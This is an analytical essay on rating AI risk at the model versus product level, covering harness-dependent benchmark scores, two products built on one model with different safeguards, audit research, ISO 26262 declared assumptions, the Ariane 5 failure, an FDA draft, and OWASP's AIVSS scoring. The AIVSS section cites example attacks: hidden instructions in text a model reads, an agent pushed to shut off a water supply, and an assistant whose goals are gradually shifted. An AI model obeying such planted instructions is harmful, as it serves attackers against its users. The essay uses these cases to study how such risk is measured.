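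The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, still did better with the adapted setup. In November 2026, it scored 100% with that setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for relying on the 99.9% when it announced Astra, describing the problem as "Same weights, different scaffolding, different score." ARC Prize considers both scores legitimate because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

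The higher score is usually the relevant one for a risk rating, because attackers can use those features too. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 80% on a similar test, Astra would have been well below it in one harness and far above it in the other. Raters should therefore name the harness they used. A capability rating may go out of date when someone writes a better harness, even if the model doesn't change.

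Developers have little reason to look for that better harness. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company which builds the strongest possible hacking system around its own model may discover a danger it can't prevent, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. They would prefer outside groups to lead such tests and use them as early warnings, so defenders have time to prepare.

ARC-AGI-3 measures skill at games with fixed rules, and it doesn't show that harm varies as much as scores do. But *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, a study of AI agents in smaller firms, also found that a configuration decision mattered far more than the choice of model.

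### One model sold as two products

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. When they launched in June 2026, Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

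The current versions follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and that organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

A rating of the weights would be the same for both products. Fable has many unknown users, but its safeguards reduce the earlier calculation's *H*, the harm that an attacker can do. Mythos has fewer users and lets them do more, but vetting them reduces *q*, the share who are attackers. Either measure could make its product's risk acceptable, but neither would help if someone stole the weights. Anthropic therefore needs a rating of the model to decide how well to guard it, and a separate rating of each product to decide who may use it.

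Safeguards can also change faster than the model they surround. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic offered a public version of such a model less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. This example doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards, because the public model, Fable 5, was also newer than the one Anthropic had first restricted.

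The safeguards don't fully match either side's position in the 2024 debate. They work outside the weights, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, but the developer runs them, and they act before any output reaches the place where an attacker would use it.

### How rarely audits look at the whole system

Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors mostly test a foundation model in isolation or treat a finished product as a black box, and so miss how the parts affect one another. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The result is a formal report about a moment of stress. The language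 model may have done exactly what its developer intended, in which case testing it alone would find nothing wrong.

This also makes it hard to assign blame. Wang and colleagues explain that under the component parts doctrine, a US legal rule, a supplier is liable only if its component was defective, the integration made it defective, or the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. To apply the rule, a court must be able to separate the component from the product, which is difficult after an integrator has trained a model further and connected it to other software.

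Some audits examine how the parts of a system fit together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on such audits, selected from 4,259 found in a late 2024 search. The search also returned duplicates and papers on other subjects, so these figures don't show what share of audits cover integration. The 58 documents suggest that the field is immature. About two thirds of them proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and 17 dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. Only six assessed whether the parts were compatible. Many treated a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. When a foundation model fed into another AI system, auditors often assessed the two separately.

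Davis and colleagues also report that over 57.3% of "responsible AI measures" target the model and only 3% the full system. These figures come from *Measuring What Matters*, in which Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) counted measures, not audits. A measure is a way to put a number on a quality such as fairness or privacy. The researchers collected 791 measures from 257 papers, and 453 of them (57.3%) assessed the model. One measure could count under several headings, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

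The 3% figure follows from the breakdown by type of harm, which implies that about 22 measures (2.8%) assessed the full system. Fifteen of those assessed sustainability, for example total energy consumption. That leaves about seven, less than 1% of all measures, for every other effect of a complete system.

The figures are also dated. Rismani and colleagues searched for papers published up to August 2023 and focused on AI for particular applications, so the percentages don't describe how developers test foundation models today. More relevant to the dispute, they found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a component to harm that users experienced. That body of research had not shown that model-level tests predict harm, though they may well do so. The best evidence would come from studying one model in many products and comparing its test results with the harm in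 each, but no such study seems to exist yet.

### Which harms vary with context

Without that evidence, the disagreement comes down to what kind of harm a rater has in mind.

| Harm | How much it varies with context | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Little | The content is harmful whatever anyone does with it |
| Copyrighted text memorised in training | Little | The problem lies in the output itself |
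| Help with weapons that could kill many people | Little with the product's purpose, greatly with its safeguards and users | Attackers can pick whichever product gives them the most help |
| Persuasive emails | Greatly | Only the sender's purpose, or the link or attachment, makes one harmful |
| Wrong medicine doses | Greatly | The patient and any later checks determine what a mistake does |
| Errors that build up between components | Completely | They exist only in the finished product |

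Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree with O'Keefe about the first row and about emails. They are more likely to disagree about weapons, where the harm depends little on a product's purpose but a good deal on how its provider runs it.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude bad medical advice from their argument and accept that studying models makes sense for it. For medicine doses, a model-level test gives an integrator part of what they need. It can estimate how often a model gets a dose wrong, at least for the test's questions and setup, but it can't establish whether a pharmacist will notice the error.

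Restricting a model can still make sense when the harm of its output depends on context. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent among the exceptions to their argument. They corrected the essay after a reader objected, because a model can't detect whether the person consented. They still considered it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images. Refusing a harmless request for a nude image is a much smaller loss than refusing to write emails, so a developer can reasonably do it without knowing the context.

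## Three ways to make a rating depend on context

Three existing schemes make a component's rating depend on how people use it. The car industry's safety standard has suppliers write down the conditions under which a part is safe. A draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rates a model by how much it influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, adjusts a flaw's CVSS severity score to account for what an AI agent can do.

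To compare the three approaches, suppose two companies build products on the same foundation model. The first product is a marketing aid that drafts advertisements, and an editor reads each one before it appears. The second is a dosing system that reads a patient's record and enters a dose in the hospital's ordering software. Some hospitals have a pharmacist independently calculate each dose before a nurse gives it, and others have no check.

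### Car parts with declared assumptions

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, engineers normally start with a whole vehicle. They list the dangerous situations a malfunction could cause and rate each on three scales.

| Scale | What engineers judge | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0 no injuries, S1 light or moderate, S2 severe but probably survivable, S3 life-threatening or fatal |
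| Exposure | How often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous | E1 very rarely, E2 under 1% of driving time, E3 from 1% to 10%, E4 over 10% |
| Controllability | How many drivers could avoid the harm | C1 at least 99%, C2 at least 90%, C3 fewer than 90% |

"Exposure" has a different meaning in banking, where it refers to how much depends on a model's output.

A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Adding the three numbers gives the same result, with a sum of 10 meaning level D, 9 C, 8 B and 7 A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management, as does any malfunction rated S0. For software, the level determines how rigorously engineers have to design and test it.

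McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that manufacturers can fit in several arrangements. If a single motor drives the rear axle and cuts out on a motorway, both wheels lose power together and the car slows in a straight line. A crash could still kill someone (S3), and the car spends much of its time at speed (E4), but nearly every driver could coast to the side (C1). The sum is 8, so the motor needs level B. If each rear wheel has its own motor and one cuts out on the motorway, the wheel that still has power pushes the car sideways. If fewer than 90% of drivers could then stay in their lane (C3), the sum is 10 and the same motor needs level D.

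These ratings are invented, but they show the difficulty for a supplier that designs the motor before it has a customer. ISO 26262 lets the supplier develop it as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a level and requirements, such as "one motor drives both rear wheels", and gives them to the manufacturer along with the part. The manufacturer must then check every assumption against the actual car. If one doesn't hold, the manufacturer analyses whether the difference affects safety. If it does, the manufacturer may have to change the car or the part. With two rear motors, for example, it could add software that cuts the second motor as soon as the first fails.

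### The assumption that destroyed Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996, destroying the four scientific satellites on board. Its guidance unit used software from Ariane 4, which had flown successfully for years.

The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven conversions that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to save processing time, because they judged that the values could not get too large. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster. The number overflowed and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as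 flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke apart.

The official inquiry found that the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. It also found that the code did not explain why three conversions were left unprotected. The engineers had reasoned about the assumption, but someone checking the new rocket would not easily have found it. When investigators later ran the software in a simulation with data from the actual flight, they reproduced the failure.

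The overflow happened after lift-off, when the calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5. The software detected the error, but its designers had programmed it to shut down in response. That made sense for a random hardware fault, but not for a mistake that the backup shared. A declared assumption therefore needs a condition, a way to check it, and a safe response if it fails.

### Writing assumptions for a foundation model

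Ariane's missing assumption would have been one line giving the range of one number. A foundation model accepts almost any text, so its developer can't describe the safe inputs as simply. But the dosing company can restrict the inputs and then write assumptions such as these.

| Assumption | How the hospital or company could check it |
|---|---|
| The product uses a named version of the model, with fixed instructions and settings | Software compares them with the approved ones |
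| The patient is an adult and the drug is one of 40 on a list | Software rejects other requests |
| The record has a kidney test from the last 48 hours | Software checks the date |
| A pharmacist works out each dose separately | The hospital plants wrong doses and counts how many the pharmacists catch |
| Real cases resemble the ones in the tests | Staff compare samples, but can miss unusual cases |

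The marketing aid needs a much shorter list. Its main assumptions might be that an editor reads every advertisement and that the firm doesn't use the tool to write instructions for taking medicines.

The last row of the table matters most, because every test result depends on it. Suppose the company tests the model on 3,000 cases drawn at random from those the hospital will see, and finds no dangerous error. A model that made such errors once in 1,000 cases would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 cases without a dangerous error. Neither test would measure the error rate for a kind of patient who wasn't in the sample.

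Someone also has to decide how many errors are too many. Rismani and colleagues found that research on responsible AI measures gave little guidance on which thresholds should lead people to change a design or stop using it.

A list of assumptions for a general-purpose model may be too vague to check or too narrow to be useful. A developer could also protect itself by declaring that a qualified person must verify every output. Few integrators would follow that rule, and the developer could blame them for any accident.

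The developer could publish assumptions and failure rates for only a few high-stakes uses and leave the rest unrated. The integrator can also limit how much it relies on the model. ISO 26262 lets engineers put the strictest requirements on a simple part that supervises a complicated one, provided the two are sufficiently independent. The dosing company could write a small conventional program that blocks any dose above the safe maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a language model. This check wouldn't catch a dose too low to cure the infection, so the model's error rate would still matter.

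### What a safety case adds

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use, can connect the developer's evidence to the integrator's. The dosing company's main claim might be that fewer than one patient in a million will receive a dangerous dose. The developer would supply evidence of how often the model makes a dangerous error under the listed conditions, and the hospital would supply evidence that those conditions hold and that the pharmacists catch most of the errors. If the model makes a dangerous error in 1 case in 10,000 and the checks miss 1 error in 100, a dangerous dose reaches the patient in 1 case in a million.

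That multiplication works only if the checks fail independently of the model. If the kidney test result in the record is wrong, the model, the program that limits doses and the pharmacist may all make the same mistake. McDermid and colleagues suggest that AI developers could judge how strong a model's safeguards are by using the methods engineers use to find such common causes of failure.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework called for a safety case at a certain level of protection, to show that incidents would stay below a set number. McDermid and colleagues object that for the most severe harms, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest counting each time a safeguard activates as an incident, since several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was hurt. A hospital could likewise count the doses blocked by its dose-limiting program and, if the monthly count suddenly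 rises from the usual five to fifty, investigate before a patient is harmed.

A safety case takes much more work than a label, and nobody can sort a thousand components by reading a safety case for each one. For the marketing aid, the risk is too small to justify writing one.

### Influence and consequence

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. It defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision that could cause harm, "and not risk intrinsic to the model". The company first states the question that the model will help answer. It then describes the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and whatever other evidence will bear on the question. The risk depends on two ratings:

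- **Model influence** is how much the model's evidence counts compared with the other evidence.
- **Decision consequence** is how significant the harm from a wrong decision would be, including how likely that harm is.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The company now wants a model to predict who is at low risk and can go home. The model alone would decide, so its influence is high. If it is wrong, someone could have a life-threatening reaction far from treatment, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high. Model risk is therefore high.

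In another example, a model examines images of vials of Drug B to see whether they contain the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

The FDA's reasoning is generous about what the sample can detect. Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials, 20 of them are bad, and the manufacturer measures 50. The sample has about a 90% chance (0.998⁵⁰) of missing all the bad vials. If a fifth of the batch were bad, the sample would almost certainly reveal it. The sample is therefore likely to catch a fault that affects the whole batch, but only the model is likely to catch a few bad vials, so whether the model's influence is low depends on the kind of fault.

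The rating doesn't include the model's error rate. It sets how much evidence a company needs, much as a bank's tiers do. The FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk models. For high-risk models, it may want full details of the design, data and testing, and it expects them to meet stricter performance standards.

### The same ratings for advertisements and doses

Neither product falls under the FDA's draft. One doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies, and the draft excludes such uses. The other, the dosing system, treats patients instead of supplying evidence about a drug. It would probably count as a medical device, and the rules for devices that use generative AI are unsettled. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks" and possible benefits for patients (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on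 generative AI regulations*). The agency is considering a "competency-based" approach (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The draft's method still works for both products. For the marketing aid, the question is which words to print. The editor makes the final choice and a mistake does little harm, so the model's influence, the consequence and the risk are all low. For the dosing system, the question is how much of a drug to give, and the consequence is high. If the pharmacist works out each dose separately, the model's influence is low and the risk is medium, as with Drug B. If nobody checks the dose, the risk is high.

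The word "separately" matters because a pharmacist who sees the model's answer first and approves it with a glance adds very little evidence. The company could still call this a human check and claim a medium rating. The most serious weakness of the FDA's method is that a model's documented influence can differ greatly from its influence in practice.

However, companies can measure influence. If a hospital plants 100 wrong doses and the pharmacists stop 60, the model in effect decides the other 40, so a rating of low influence would be hard to defend. The FDA also encourages companies to discuss the rating with the agency early, so the company isn't the only judge. Most integrators of foundation models have no regulator to consult about each use.

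The FDA's proposal still appears to be a draft as of early December. The comment period closed in April 2025, and Drug Discovery News noted more than a year later that no final version had come out. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency received more than 100 comments. PhRMA, the drug industry's lobby group, asked it to distinguish more carefully between models with different levels of autonomy and to define the word "model". In July 2026, the FDA's drug centre added a different AI document to its plans for the year, about checking software used in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). The agency has lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes uncertainty about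 how fast its AI plans will proceed.

### Adding an agent's abilities to a CVSS score

OWASP bases its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on the idea that an agent's abilities make an ordinary software flaw more dangerous. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a reporting tool might read a database. If the tool is an agent that can also send email, the same flaw might let the attacker send the data to a competitor. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

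An assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The scores below are illustrative, and the dosing system is the version that has no pharmacist's check.

| Factor | What a score of 1 means | Marketing aid | Dosing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful access to other software | 0 | 0.5 |
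| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly control its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Broad information about its surroundings drives its decisions | 0 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | The same input can lead to very different actions | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | People can't trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It keeps memories from one session to the next | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | It can take on different roles or permissions | 0 | 0 |
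| Multi-agent | It works within a complex group of agents | 0 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | It can change its own tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **2.5** | **6** |

The score then takes two steps:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection. OWASP's defaults are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1 for the mitigation factor.

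Suppose that anyone with an ordinary account can hide an instruction in text that the model reads and slightly alter its output. In one of OWASP's examples, a flaw that an ordinary user can trigger and that has a low impact on integrity has a base score of 5.3. With the default multipliers:

Marketing aid: 5.3 + (4.7 × 0.25 × 0.97) = 6.44, which rounds to 6.4 (Medium)

Dosing system: 5.3 + (4.7 × 0.6 × 0.97) = 8.04, which rounds to 8.0 (High)

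The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't reflect that a wrong dose can kill someone, because all ten factors describe what the agent can do and none describes what its actions affect. If the marketing firm removed its editor and let the model publish advertisements by itself, with the same answers on the other factors as the dosing system, it would also score 8.0. CVSS base scores don't measure injuries either. A careful analyst might give the dosing flaw a higher base score because a changed dose is a serious loss of integrity, but so is an advertisement that an attacker could rewrite completely.

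OWASP's own examples have this problem. An attack that makes an agent shut off a city's water supply scores 9.2, while one that uses a fake identity to extort a chief executive scores 9.3. But OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a severity band, so both attacks are rated Critical.

### How far to trust the adjusted score

The formula pushes scores towards the top of the scale. In OWASP's ten examples, the base scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three flaws rated Medium and one Low. The adjusted scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven flaws rated Critical and three High. The adjusted scores therefore do little to help a security team decide what to fix first.

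Small judgements can still change the label. In the example with the base score of 2.1, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals through conversation. OWASP gives the assistant 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goals. But under OWASP's scoring guide, 1 is for an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and run code, and 0.5 is for one that can change only its instructions or settings. With 0.5, the final score would drop from 7.1 (High) to 6.7 (Medium).

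OWASP does not appear to have published any test of whether different assessors agree or whether flaws with higher scores cause more harm. It calls the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. The equal weighting of the ten factors is also a judgement. CVSS has some evidence behind it, as a study showed that its older formula matches its makers' opinions.

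OWASP could reply that the individual answers are useful and that it warns users not to average the scores or read much into the decimals. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises a company to restrict what the agent can do instead of focusing on fixing the flaw. That is good advice for hidden instructions, which developers can't reliably block, but it makes less sense for an ordinary bug, since a complete fix would leave nothing to score. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method based on SSVC, which may suit these questions better than a formula.

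### How the schemes compare

| | Declared assumptions | Influence and consequence | OWASP's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information? | The maker writes the assumptions and the integrator checks them | The integrator, ideally in discussion with a regulator | Usually the vendor for the base score, and the integrator for the rest |
| Can people compare products? | Only if the assumptions are similar | Roughly, as low, medium or high | By severity band, but many flaws end up in the top two |
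| What triggers a new rating? | A change that breaks an assumption | A new question or a new role for the model | New tools, models or threats, and scheduled reviews |
| How could an integrator understate the danger? | By skipping the checks | By exaggerating the other evidence | By claiming strong protection |

Of the three methods, declaring assumptions requires the most from the maker. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends that developers tell the companies building on their models about risk factors and circumstances that could lead to harm. That information covers most of what a list of assumptions needs. An integrator can use the FDA's method without the maker's help, but must then gather its own evidence that the model is good enough.

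The car industry's scales allow a rough comparison of the results for the two products. A bad advertisement injures nobody (S0). A wrong dose can kill (S3), and the hospital often treats patients for whom an error would be dangerous (E4). Suppose the pharmacists catch between 90% and 99% of wrong doses (C2), and that without them the harm would be rated C3.

| Product | Car industry's scales | FDA's method | OWASP's score |
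|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing aid with an editor | No level | Low | 6.4, Medium |
| Dosing system with a pharmacist | C | Medium | 7.6, High |
| Dosing system without a check | D | High | 8.0, High |

Removing the pharmacist raises the result by a full level in the first two columns. In OWASP's formula, it changes one factor, autonomy, from 0 to 1, and the score stays in the same band. The company could also count the pharmacist a second time, as strong protection, which would cut the score from 7.6 to 5.1 and put the dosing system below the marketing aid. The FDA's method makes this double counting harder. Companies have to judge the consequence without regard to how they use the model, so a pharmacist can lower only the influence.

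With a new version of the model, the hospital would know that the old test results no longer apply, because the named version is one of the declared assumptions. The FDA's rating would stay the same because the question and the model's role haven't changed, but the company would need new evidence that the model performs well enough. OWASP calls for a reassessment when a company introduces a new model, but the ten answers would probably be the same even if the new version made twice as many mistakes.

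OWASP's score is the easiest to understate. Scores can reach 10 before mitigation, but a company that claims strong protection can't get more than 6.7, so none of its flaws will be rated High or Critical, however dangerous they are. OWASP tries to prevent this by assuming weak protection unless the assessor can show otherwise.

All three schemes therefore need someone to check the integrator's answers. In traditional safety engineering, according to McDermid and colleagues, reviewers generally have to be more independent as the potential for harm grows. The FDA can question a drug company's rating before it accepts the evidence. OWASP recommends that a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff classify each agent before release, but the committee's members work for the company that wants to release the agent.
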